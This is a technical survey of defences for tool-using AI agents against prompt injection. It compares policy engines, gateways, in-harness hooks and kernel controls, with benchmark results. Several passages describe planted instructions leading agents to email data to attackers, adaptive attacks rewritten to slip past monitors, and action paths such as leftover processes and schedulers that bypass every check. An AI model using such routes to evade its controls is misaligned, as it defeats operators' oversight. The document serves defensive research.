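Later tests on other models found a much larger loss of utility. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with GPT-4.1. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, but the agent completed only 38.0% of tasks without an attack, compared with 82.7% when CaMeL was not used. They enforced CaMeL's security policies and had nobody to approve blocked actions, which probably explains part of the difference. They were also comparing CaMeL with their own system. CaMeL's security held up, but the seven-point loss in the original test is a poor guide to how much utility another company would lose.

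Origin rules also depend on correct labels. If a developer marks the whole customer database as trusted, a note that an outsider wrote in a customer's record is trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues point out that FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. In their view, none of the systems they surveyed adequately specifies how to assign labels.

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read a database that contained a planted instruction, and a second passed a summary to a third, which sent messages. The third agent treated the summary as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and emailed the data to the attacker. An extension of CaMeL fixes this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels.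 On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, it reduced attack success to 0.0%, from 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and 12.9% with no protection, although the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited this flaw.

A program can also reveal private information without sending it to a forbidden recipient. The CaMeL paper shows that an observer can sometimes infer a private value from the program's behaviour, such as whether it stopped with an error.

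### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL's planning model must write its program before the ticket is read. This works for "pay this bill" but not for "deal with whatever the customer wants". Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its original plan.

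Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, with 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to replan and includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring all outside instructions.

With GPT-4o and no defence, agents completed 53.3% of tasks when there was no attack, and 37.8% of attacks succeeded. Progent reduced attack success to 1.7%, but agents completed 6.7% of tasks. With CaMeL, on all four models in the main comparison, no attacks succeeded but agents completed no tasks. Li and colleagues explain that Progent's policy writer struggled to choose permissions from a larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until the policy blocked almost every useful tool.

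Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25.0% of tasks, but that was less than half the undefended rate. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, completed 53.4% of tasks under attack, but 9.0% of the attacks succeeded.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models, so AgentDyn is better evidence about lost utility than about security. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. The results therefore apply to unattended agents, which are affected most when a rule blocks something legitimate.

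The support agent's work is closer to the tasks in AgentDyn than to paying a known bill, because the tickets determine what it has to do. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks where the agent must act on untrusted content the deepest open problem for these defences. The usual solution is to ask a person to approve the action. But people who get many requests tend to stop reading them, and an attacker can try to deceive the approver.

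### Letting a model judge part of the decision

Several newer systems use a model for the parts of a decision that rules handle badly. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) limits the model to narrow questions of fact. When the support agent proposes an email, ActGov fills in a fixed record about it. Code supplies facts such as which tool the agent wants to use. A model supplies facts that require reading, such as whether the recipient's address came from the user or from untrusted content. The model must choose each answer from a fixed list. Deterministic rules then allow or block the email.

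ActGov's rules have three layers. One limits the agent to the tools and resources its task needs. Another prohibits certain actions in every task. The last adds conditions for uncertain cases, such as requiring approval if the source of an address is unclear.

Before deployment, a solver searches for a combination of facts in which the rules would permit something a stated safety property forbids. If it finds one, the rules have to change; otherwise, they satisfy that property for every possible record. But the proof doesn't cover whether the records are true. If an attacker gets the model to treat an outside address as one the employee provided, ActGov applies its proven rules to a false fact.

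Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDyn with four models. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, attack success fell from 8.6% to 0.7%. Without an attack, the agent completed 60.0% of the tasks with ActGov, 76.7% with no defense and 21.7% with Progent. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ActGov with any of the four models. But with DeepSeek-v4-pro, the agent completed more tasks with Progent (81.6%) than with ActGov (75.5%), and 0.8% of attacks succeeded against Progent.

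These results probably overstate how well ActGov performs. A model wrote ActGov's rules over ten rounds, with human review, using half of each benchmark's attack cases. The testers then evaluated the rules on the other half, which could include the same user tasks paired with different attacks. When they applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of the tasks. With rules developed on AgentDyn, it completed 22.4% of AgentDojo's tasks. A company that adds tools or kinds of work should therefore expect ActGov to block far too much until someone revises the rules.

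Hempel and colleagues' system, KAIROS, applies the rules first and uses a model only for the cases they leave open. It allows an action if the values that control it, such as an email's recipient, come from trusted sources and the data is permitted to go to that destination. It can hold many of the other actions while the agent continues working, then use a separate model to approve or refuse them before they take effect. An administrator can also forbid some actions outright, and the model can't override that.

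On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, KAIROS reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks, slightly more than it did without KAIROS. The rules alone released 83% of the actions in those attack-free runs.

Hempel and colleagues then removed the model, so KAIROS refused every action the rules couldn't approve. Attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. This is the clearest measurement of how much strict rules reduce task completion, because everything else stayed the same. It also suggests that the rules provided most of the security, while the model let the agent do legitimate work that the rules didn't cover.

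JevAct, described in *Think Before You Act* (2026), combines code and a model to make agents more reliable rather than to stop attackers. Code checks facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts, and a small decision model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the user asked for the action. If a check fails, the proposal goes back to the agent for revision. But after two revisions of a call that changes data, JevAct carries out the next proposal without checking it. That is tolerable in a tool that catches honest mistakes, but under attack, a harmful call could go through if the agent kept proposing it.

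### Attacks designed to defeat the rules

The AgentDojo results above come from static attacks, so Narisetty and colleagues tested in June 2026 whether Progent would also withstand an adaptive attack. Shi and colleagues had already attacked their own policy-writing model and succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, but they used only GPT-4o as the agent.

The replication used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the policy writer. It covered three of AgentDojo's four settings, using the first eight user tasks and all the injection tasks in each. The testers ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that updates Progent's policy, the only part of Progent that an attacker's text can influence directly.

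| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under standard attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

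Progent stopped about five out of six attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. But the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls for each. The number of completed tasks stayed almost the same in Banking but roughly halved in the other two settings. In Workspace, this loss brought no measurable gain in security, because the undefended model already ignored every planted instruction.

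The security result therefore comes from sixteen user tasks in two settings, one weak model and one type of adaptive attack. The adaptive attack may have been weaker than the standard one, because text written to persuade the policy writer may have persuaded the agent less. Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks optimised with access to the model's weights, or attacks that use only actions the policy already permits. Their company builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, but they are open about these limits.

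Hempel and colleagues report results from a stronger adaptive test, AutoDojo, in which a language model rewrites each attack over six rounds to get past the defence. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 52.4% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 7.7% against Progent and 8.8% against KAIROS. The attacker could see only whether an attack had worked, so one with more information might do better. The attacks that got past KAIROS targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The judging model treated the document's instructions as the user's own, and it could easily make the same mistake with a support ticket.

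Even without an adaptive attacker, Progent has not always matched the 1.0% attack success rate first reported for it. When Hempel and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo's standard attacks, 11.5% succeeded, compared with 47.0% against the undefended agent. Together, the tests suggest that rules on tool calls resist adaptive attacks much better than the guard models that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025. But they don't justify promising near-zero attack success, because the result depends on which model writes the policy and which tasks the agent performs.

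### Harmful text in a permitted message

Rules about calls, history and origin don't stop an attacker who only wants to change what the agent writes, for example by altering the refund terms in a reply to the right customer. The CaMeL and Progent papers both exclude such harms from what their systems protect against.

In Palumbo and colleagues' AgentDojo test of FORGE, some attacks counted as successful only because the agent attempted the attacker's tool calls, even though FORGE blocked them. Excluding those cases lowers the attack success rate under the more precise policy from 0.9% to 0.2%. The remaining successes involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check.

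An attacker can also influence which permitted option an agent chooses, such as which of several suitable products it recommends. Shi and colleagues place this outside Progent's scope, because the task legitimately requires every call the agent makes.

### Who writes the rules?

Most company policies exist only in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into rules that these systems can enforce. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated descriptions into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Planning problems are harder to express than rules about email recipients, so models may well make fewer errors with simple access rules. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of their main findings as very uncertain.

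JevAct's developers found a typical error in how the model translated policies into checks. A telecom policy required the agent to turn on roaming if the customer was travelling. The model turned this into a check that passed if roaming was on or the customer was not travelling. The check could pass when nobody had asked the customer about travel, so the developers told the model not to treat an undiscussed condition as ruled out. They also removed questions that produced too many objections in development. For airline tasks, they turned off the entire check on transfers to human staff after it flagged 26% of the transfers in conversations that had otherwise gone well.

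Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking a translated policy in both directions. A reviewer confirms that every requirement in the original policy has a rule, then that every rule has a basis in the original. Software can also look for contradictions and redundant rules. For the support agent, the first check would reveal a missing rule about who may receive customer data, and the second would reveal a rule that blocks all outside email although the company only meant to protect customer records.

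## Which of an agent's actions does each position check?

Even a perfect rule about the support agent's email cannot stop one of the agent's scripts from sending data over its own network connection. Saltzer and Schroeder addressed this problem in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their eight principles for controlling access to data, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object. They called it the "primary underpinning of the protection system" and added that it depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request.

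*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, had already described a component that would do this, called the reference monitor. It must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to test completely. Anderson argued that any program it doesn't run for becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same standards. By that reasoning, a company that checks only the support agent's tool calls is trusting every script the agent runs as much as it trusts the control.

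### Fifteen paths from decision to effect

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure how much of an agent's activity a control checks. They list 15 action paths, the routes from a model's decision to its effect. The table shows which controls can check each path without enforcing rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

| Path | Control outside the kernel that can check it |
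|---|---|
| A tool that works only in the harness's memory | In the harness |
| A program that the harness launches and waits for | In the harness |
| A call to a tool server over HTTP | Gateway or in the harness |
| A call to a tool server that the harness runs as a child process | Gateway, if it carries local calls, or in the harness |
| A call to a tool server over another local connection | Gateway, if it carries local calls, or in the harness |
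| A tool that itself calls a tool server | Gateway, if the inner call goes through it |
| An MCP request other than a tool call | Gateway, if it evaluates such requests |
| Work passed to another agent | Gateway or in the harness, depending on the set-up |
| An effect that the harness produces from the model's text without a tool call | None, but a network block can stop it if the effect is a connection |
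| A direct network connection | None, but a network block can stop it |
| A file or network operation by the harness's own code | None |
| Contact with another local program that acts for the agent or relays its traffic | None |
| A job handed to a scheduler or similar service | None |
| A process that keeps running after its tool call has ended | None |
| A request from a tool server back to the harness | None |

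Toyoda and colleagues compiled the list from existing harnesses, in discussion with two AI models, and it may well omit some paths.

The last five bypass every gateway and every check inside the harness. An in-process check runs just before the harness carries out a tool call, so it can't examine what a leftover process does an hour later. A scheduler runs its job outside the harness.

A company can remove some of these paths so that it doesn't need rules for them. It can end leftover processes when a tool call finishes, deny the agent access to the machine's schedulers, and turn off requests from tool servers if the harness allows that.

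### Eight designs and their derived coverage

Toyoda and colleagues worked out what should happen to each path under eight designs. One has no controls. Three use gateways. The first covers HTTP tool servers, the second adds a block on direct outbound traffic, and the third keeps that block and also carries calls to local tool servers. Three more work inside the harness. One uses the harness's own permission system, another combines that system with an HTTP gateway, and the third uses an in-process policy engine. The eighth design enforces rules in the kernel.

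A path is "checked" if it crosses an enforcement point, "prevented" if something outside the policy, such as a network block, stops it, and "bypassed" if neither happens. Some results depend on how the company has connected its agents and tools.

| Position of the control | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
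| The same, with outbound traffic blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with outbound traffic blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| In the harness (all three designs) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only tools that work entirely in the harness's memory bypass a kernel control, because they never use a file, a network connection or another process.

Most of the products in the earlier sections are at positions with low counts. Toyoda and colleagues classify LiteLLM and agentgateway under more than one gateway design, because their coverage depends on what a company routes through them. Progent, CaMeL, FORGE and LlamaFirewall are in-process engines. Most of these classifications come from documentation rather than tests.

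A low count doesn't always mean poor protection, because each path counts once no matter how often an agent uses it. An agent that can only call HTTP tool servers and can't run code may have just one path, and a gateway there would check everything it does. The support agent has many more paths mainly because it runs scripts.

The count also depends on who lists the paths. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes checks on tool calls inside an operating system for agents, originally claimed that all 123 paths were checked. Its author later rebuilt the list, found that 43 of 59 paths were checked, and withdrew the claim.

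### Comparing a control's log with the kernel's record

A control's log omits whatever bypassed the control, so guardscope compares the log with an independent record. In its first stage, guardscope analyses the control's source code to predict which paths the control can check. In the second, it runs the control and observes what happens.

The run starts with an action that the policy must deny. It continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal, since otherwise a control that was still starting up would appear to have missed actions. A real harness then carries out 15 prepared actions without a language model, so the actions are the same in every run. These 15 actions exercise only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, calls to a tool server running as a child process, direct operations by the harness, and direct network connections.

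During the run, a separate sensor called Tracee records kernel activity using eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, verified programs inside the kernel. Each tool call carries an identifier, which the control copies into its log so that guardscope can match the log entry to the call. For actions that bypass the control, the test fixes the target in advance so that guardscope can find them in Tracee's record.

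guardscope doesn't take a logged denial on trust. It looks for signs of the action in the kernel's record, and if the action took place anyway, it reports that the denial failed. Without the sensor, it labels all its results as unverified.

### What the test runs found

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight were file writes, process launches, direct network connections and attempts to read credentials.

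| Control tested | Seven tool calls | Eight other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | Only HTTP calls checked | None checked |
| The same, with outbound traffic blocked | Only HTTP calls checked | Two prevented |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with outbound traffic blocked | All checked | Two prevented |
| In the harness | All checked | None checked |
| ActPlane, in the kernel | None checked | Seven checked |

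In these runs, Toyoda and colleagues used the gateway from Microsoft's toolkit and a harness called Pi. When they repeated the HTTP gateway test with OpenClaw, they got identical counts. This suggests that the control's position, rather than the harness, determined the result, though they compared the two harnesses under only one design.

ActPlane was the only kernel-level control tested. The 13 derived paths are an upper limit for any kernel-level control, since a real one checks only the operations its developers have hooked. ActPlane recorded no decision on any of the seven tool calls, and it missed one direct network message because of a gap its documentation acknowledges. It also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions tried, which limited the test.

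Measurements support the derived results for the four paths tested. The results for the other eleven, including all those that depend on the set-up, come from analysis alone. "Checked" means only that an action reached the control, which may still allow it because of a bad rule.

### Whether checking a launch covers the program

According to the analysis, a control inside the harness checks programs that the harness launches. The runs appear to contradict this, because process launches bypassed these controls every time.

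This is probably because of how the test launched the programs. Its actions don't include a tool call that leads the harness to launch a program, so the harness's code seems to have launched them directly, with no tool call for the control to examine. If so, the runs provide no evidence about the usual case, in which the model requests a tool that runs a script.

Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's built-in file tools as an example of direct operations, which in their analysis bypass every in-harness control. But a hook that runs before each tool call can examine a proposed file edit if the harness treats the edit as a tool call. A team should test this in its own harness before concluding that its hooks miss file edits.

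Even in the usual case, the in-process layer examines a script only before it starts. guardscope counts everything the script then does as covered by that one decision, except for opening network connections. Those are a separate path, which the in-harness designs don't check.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) demonstrates the weakness with a malicious tool for coding agents. The tool did what its description promised but also deleted a system file. Two defences that examined only the conversation or the tool calls let it through because both the call and its result looked normal. A third avoided the attack only because it refused 31 of the agent's 39 harmless calls, so the agent never used the malicious tool.

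### Enforcing rules in the kernel

A program must make system calls to the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network, even when it runs inside a script. A control in the kernel can therefore stop operations that never appear in a tool call.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, describe a language for writing such rules. For example:

```
kill exec "git" "commit" unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0
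```

This rule stops an agent from committing code until a test run has succeeded, whether the agent commits through a tool call or from a script it wrote earlier. But it identifies the operation by the program's name, so it would miss a different program that did the same job.

ActPlane can also track where data goes. When a process reads a protected file, ActPlane labels the process and passes the label to any files it writes and any programs it starts. A rule can then block outside connections from labelled processes. Such a rule could keep exported customer data inside the company even if one of the support agent's scripts read the file and another tried to send the data. But the labels normally last for the whole session, so a long-running agent may eventually be unable to make legitimate connections.

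A `block` rule prevents an operation, while a `kill` rule ends the process after the operation has happened. In Joos and Pradel's example, a monitor that reacted after the event correctly flagged the deletion and ended the process, but the file was already gone. Actions that a company can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending data to an outsider, therefore need a rule that acts beforehand.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 rules from real software projects. For each rule, a model generated two sequences of work that complied and three that broke the rule: one directly, one through a script and one inside something that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. A guard model, pattern matching on tool calls, and the data-tracking system FIDES each detected between 34% and 40%. These three did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but handled almost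 none of the scripted or harmless-looking ones correctly.

When ActPlane explained why it refused an action, agents went on to comply after 86 of the 88 violations it detected, compared with 31.4% when it gave only a generic refusal. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sequences, mostly because a model had translated the project's policy into an overly broad rule.

Checking so many operations adds little overhead. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a typical agent workload by 1.9%, and by at most 8.4% when the machine was compiling a large program.

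### What a system call leaves out

A gateway can read a tool call's name and arguments, and the harness can also read the conversation. A kernel-level control mainly has access to file paths, network addresses and the history of each process. If the support agent's ticket and email tools are on the same remote server, fetching a ticket and emailing a stranger may both appear as encrypted traffic to one address, so a kernel rule could block the server but not emails to a particular recipient.

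The 13 paths are therefore a measure of reach. They don't mean that a company could enforce its email policy on 13 paths.

Zheng and colleagues studied instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects to estimate how many real policies suit kernel enforcement. Of the 1,361 policies they found, 45% concerned operations that ActPlane could check, such as running a command or writing to a folder. Another 38% depended on what a file contained, and 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or writing style. A company assistant that mostly writes to customers would probably have a smaller share of policies that the kernel could enforce.

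The same limit appears in a benchmark of 361 workplace tasks, where an agent without ActPlane did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane prevented 78 of these failures using rules that a model had written from the task descriptions. The rest involved harmful messages, unsafe file contents, or changes inside a remote service, where ActPlane had no suitable hook. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

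Zou and colleagues identify other attacks that produce no suspicious system call. At the kernel level, an instruction planted in a tool's result is ordinary data, a file write based on poisoned memory is an ordinary write, and passing work to an agent with greater privileges is ordinary communication between programs.

Some newer systems try to give kernel-level checks more context. AgentBouncer uses a model to judge whether an unusual system call is necessary and safe, given the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's reason for making it. In Joos and Pradel's test of 340 attacks on coding agents, AgentBouncer reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. When there was no attack, agents completed 72.94% of tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it. It added about a third of a cent and 47 seconds to each task, a delay that is acceptable for long coding jobs but slow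 for a customer waiting for an answer.

AgentBouncer caches its decisions for the rest of the run to limit the delay. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about such caching because a cached decision can become out of date. AgentBouncer looks up cached decisions by the operation and its target, not by the tool call responsible. If it lets one tool read a customer file for a good reason, another tool could later read the same file for a bad one.

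*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that works out which files and network addresses the user's request covers. Argus holds other risky operations, such as sending data elsewhere, until a further check approves them, and uses a model for cases that its rules can't settle. In tests with four models, it stopped between 61.1% and 100% of attacks, averaging 74.1%. Its guarantees don't extend to attacks that use only permitted operations, such as putting false information into a file that the user asked the agent to edit.

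### Coverage from combined layers

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining gateways with in-harness controls gives a company more information about each action but no additional coverage. They are right about coverage for the five paths that bypass all of those designs, because a path that every control misses remains unchecked when the controls are combined.

As a general rule, though, it understates the value of combining them. If a company adds a gateway and an outbound block to an in-harness control, customer data can't leave through direct network connections, even though those connections count as prevented rather than checked. The runs confirmed this for both direct network actions. Adding the gateway and block is probably the most useful change the company could make for the support agent's scripts.

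A gateway can also check some paths that an in-harness control misses, such as a tool that itself calls a tool server. In guardscope's analysis, whether a gateway alone checks this path depends on the set-up, but the analysis lists the path as bypassed when a gateway is combined with the harness's permission system. This looks like an error, because the gateway could still check the inner call. Combining the separate results for an in-harness control and a gateway with a full network block gives five paths checked, one prevented, up to four more covered if the set-up is right, and five still open.

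Adding the kernel control raises the total more. The in-harness controls checked all seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions, so together they would have checked 14 of the 15. The remaining action was a direct network message. The outbound block stopped both direct network actions in the gateway runs, so a deployment with all three controls should have checked or prevented every action in the test. But nobody ran the three together, and the test covered only four paths.

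The combined layers would still apply different rules to different paths. The in-process layer could compare an email's recipient with the customer's record, while ActPlane could check a script's connection only against a rule about files and addresses. A company would need to write the ActPlane rule separately and accept that it will sometimes block legitimate work.

Hempel and colleagues isolate the agent so that everything it sends or receives has to pass through KAIROS's monitor, whichever tool or script is responsible. This way, they don't have to list every path. The company then has to make sure the isolation has no other exits, and provide a route through the monitor for each service the agent needs. Someone will probably notice if the company forgets a service, because the agent can't use it, whereas in a design that checks paths one by one, the agent can use a forgotten path unchecked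 without anyone noticing.

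## Which agent frameworks and deployments does each approach fit?

Which of these controls a company can combine depends on what it can change. The company must control the network to use a gateway and the machine to use a kernel rule. An in-process check needs a place to attach in the agent's code. Developers usually build that code with a framework, a library that supplies the agent loop, so the choice of framework determines where the check can go.

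### Extension points in the main frameworks

Gateways fit almost any framework, because the developer only has to change the address at which the agent reaches its tools, as Errico notes. In-process checks vary much more, especially in how they treat subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work) and provider-hosted tools (tools such as web search that run on the model provider's servers).

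| Framework | Extension point | Can it block a tool call? | Subagents | Provider-hosted tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | `wrap_tool_call` middleware | Yes | Depends on the type of subagent | Probably not covered |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tool guardrails and approvals | Yes, for functions the developer defines | Covered if they use the guarded tool | Guardrails don't cover them |
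| Claude Agent SDK | `PreToolUse` hook | Yes | Covered | Not specified |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Middleware | Yes | Can receive a narrower set of permissions | Not specified |
| Google ADK | Plugins | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| CrewAI | Task decorators or tool wrappers | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| PydanticAI | An adapter | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
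| LlamaIndex | An agent worker class | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The first four rows are based on what each framework's maker has published. The last four rely mainly on Microsoft, whose April announcement of the Agent Governance Toolkit names the integrations but doesn't specify what they can block. For CrewAI, Microsoft mentions task decorators, while Errico describes wrappers around tools. This difference could matter because a wrapper can examine every tool call, but a task decorator might run only once even if the task involves many calls.

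In LangChain, a `wrap_tool_call` function receives the proposed call and a handler that runs the tool. According to LangChain's *Custom middleware*, the function can run the handler once to allow the call, several times to retry it, or not at all to block it. LangChain also supplies ready-made middleware that pauses for human approval or limits the number of tool calls.

When a developer adds several pieces of middleware, the first in the list wraps all the others. LangChain recommends putting critical middleware first, but later middleware could then change the arguments after the policy check has approved them. A check on an email's recipient is therefore safer at the end of the list, closest to the tool.

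### Subagents and built-in tools

Suppose the support agent hands some of its tickets to a subagent. In Deep Agents, LangChain's library for agents that delegate work, a subagent is "isolated" by default, meaning it receives only a description of its task. According to LangChain's *Subagents*, the subagent inherits the main agent's tools but not its custom middleware. It could therefore send email without the recipient check that applies to the main agent.

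Subagents inherit the main agent's approval settings and file permissions by default. "Forked" subagents, which also receive the main agent's conversation, inherit its middleware as well. Deep Agents adds a general-purpose subagent unless the developer turns it off, so developers should check whether their middleware covers subagents even if they never defined one.

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, the recipient check belongs on the email tool itself. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that a guardrail on the user's input runs only for the first agent in a chain, and one on the final output only for the agent that produces it. A tool guardrail runs whenever an agent calls the tool it is attached to. Human approval also works when the call comes from a nested agent.

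By default, input guardrails run at the same time as the agent to save time. OpenAI warns that the agent may therefore have already used a tool by the time the guardrail rejects the input. Developers can make the guardrail finish before the agent starts.

The SDK's tool guardrails also don't cover some of its most powerful tools. As of March 2026, the JavaScript version did not apply them to provider-hosted tools or to its built-in tools for running shell commands, patching files and operating a computer. If the support agent ran its scripts through the built-in shell tool, the guardrail on the email tool would still work, but no tool guardrail would check the scripts. Protections in a provider's own products may not carry over to applications built with its SDK. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automatic reviewer, but applications built with the Agents SDK don't inherit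 it.

LangChain notes that some models come with web search and code interpreters that run on the provider's servers. Middleware around the harness's own tool calls presumably can't block these tools, because the harness never runs them. The simplest protection is to leave them off. A model gateway could also refuse requests that turn them on.

Hooks in the Claude Agent SDK run inside subagents, and their input identifies the subagent. A `PreToolUse` hook runs for every tool call unless the developer restricts it to particular tools, which can leave gaps. For example, a sample hook from Anthropic is meant to stop the model from writing to a file of secrets, but it runs only for the file-writing and file-editing tools, so it misses changes made through the command line. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for those. The sample hook also fails on Windows, where file paths use backslashes.

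Microsoft's toolkit can narrow permissions as work passes between agents. Siddique explains that in Microsoft Agent Framework, a coordinating agent declares a plan, and each subagent receives permission for only part of it. The toolkit can also add up activity across agents. In one example, three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls in a minute, exceeding their shared limit of 100. Separate limits of 100 per agent would not have caught this. The shared limit works only if every agent reports its calls.

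### What "supports" can mean

A claim that a product "supports twelve frameworks" could mean twelve maintained integrations that block harmful calls, or a few of those and some sample code. Integrations can vary this way even within one toolkit, as in Microsoft's April announcement. Those for the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph were published packages. Dify, a platform for building agents, listed a plugin in its marketplace, and the Haystack framework's integration was part of Haystack itself. PydanticAI had "a working adapter", which Microsoft still counted as a shipped integration.

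Siddique's post also includes five complete sample agents for industries such as banking and healthcare. Siddique warns that the samples are not production-ready security configurations, but a buyer could easily mistake them for five supported uses.

Even a maintained, blocking integration can cover only some of a framework's tools. Arcjet, a security company, documents integrations with at least ten frameworks. Its adapter for the OpenAI Agents SDK can deny calls to developer-written functions, but Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* excludes provider-hosted tools, MCP servers, agents used as tools, and computer and shell tools. If the support agent's email tool were on an MCP server, this adapter would never check an email. Arcjet also notes that code handling the SDK's tool-start event can only observe the call, so a product built on that event could record a leak of customer data but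 not prevent it.

Two products can also support the same framework at different points in the agent loop. For example, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails now has middleware for LangChain agents. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware*, the middleware runs checks before and after every model call, including when the model's reply contains a tool call, so it can intervene before the harness runs the tool. But it doesn't wrap the tool itself, so it checks the tool's result only when the harness is about to send that result to the model, after any harmful action by the tool has taken effect.

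For each framework a vendor lists, a buyer should find out which hook the product uses, whether that hook can block a call, and which tools it doesn't cover.

### How framework updates change a hook

The buyer should also ask which version of the framework the vendor tested. Errico advises against relying on an SDK if the framework changes quickly, because each update can require work on the integration. The original checks may also miss tools that developers add later.

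An update to Claude Code, the program that runs these hooks, can change the protection they provide even when the customer's own code stays the same. Anthropic's version notes contain several examples. Before version 2.1.208, a tool call could go ahead if a user interrupted the agent while a hook was still checking it. Version 2.1.314 extended hooks for shell commands to Monitor, a separate tool that also runs commands. In older versions, the same hook would have left Monitor's commands unchecked.

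What happens when a hook fails also depends on the version. If a `PreToolUse` hook crashes or returns nothing, the call normally continues to Claude Code's ordinary permission checks. If the hook takes too long, Claude Code blocks the call. Newer versions of the SDK let a developer block the call after a crash too. If the installed Claude Code doesn't support that option, the SDK reports an error and sends no prompt. This is a good design because the developer learns immediately that the protection is missing.

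Updates can also add new routes or remove old ones. Version 0.7.13 of LangChain's Deep Agents added forked subagents as a beta feature, with different inheritance rules from isolated subagents. According to Arcjet, OpenAI retired its Assistants API on August 26, 2026, so governance code written for it had to move to another interface. A company can avoid unexpected changes by pinning the framework's version and repeating a test with a forbidden call before each update.

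### AARM's four architectures

Errico's February 2026 AARM specification compares the places where a company can enforce rules, including gateways, SDKs, the kernel and vendor integration, in which the company hosting an agent lets customers attach their own policies.

| | Gateway | SDK | Kernel | Vendor integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator must control | Network | Agent's code | Machine | Policy only |
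| Resistance to bypass | High | Medium | Very high | Depends on the vendor |
| Context available | Limited | Full | None | Depends on the vendor |
| Integration effort | Low | Medium | None | Low, if hooks exist |
| Added delay | Medium | Low | Very low | Medium |
| Works for an agent hosted by its vendor | No | No | No | Yes |

These ratings are Errico's judgement, not measurements. The general pattern is convincing, since code inside the agent has the most context and the kernel is the hardest layer to bypass, but several entries need qualification.

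The gateway's "high" resistance depends on a network that forces tool traffic through it. Without that, Toyoda and colleagues found that an HTTP gateway misses most of the routes an agent can use to act. Errico also says that a gateway blocks calls when it fails, although agentgateway can be set to let calls through when its policy server is down.

The kernel's rating of "none" for effort is too low. Nobody has to change the agent's code, but the company still has to write the rules and run a compatible kernel. The "none" for context is also too low, since ActPlane can track which processes have read a protected file. But the kernel does not have access to the user's request, so Errico treats kernel enforcement as a supplement to the other architectures and doesn't accept it alone as meeting the specification.

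The differences in delay are unlikely to decide anything, because a model call usually takes far longer.

### An agent the company hosts itself

A company that controls the agent's code, network and machine can use every approach. For this case, Errico recommends an in-process check as the main control, a gateway for tools that use a standard protocol, and kernel rules as a backstop. If the company runs its code on a managed platform, it may have no access to the kernel. If it controls only the network, the gateway becomes the main option.

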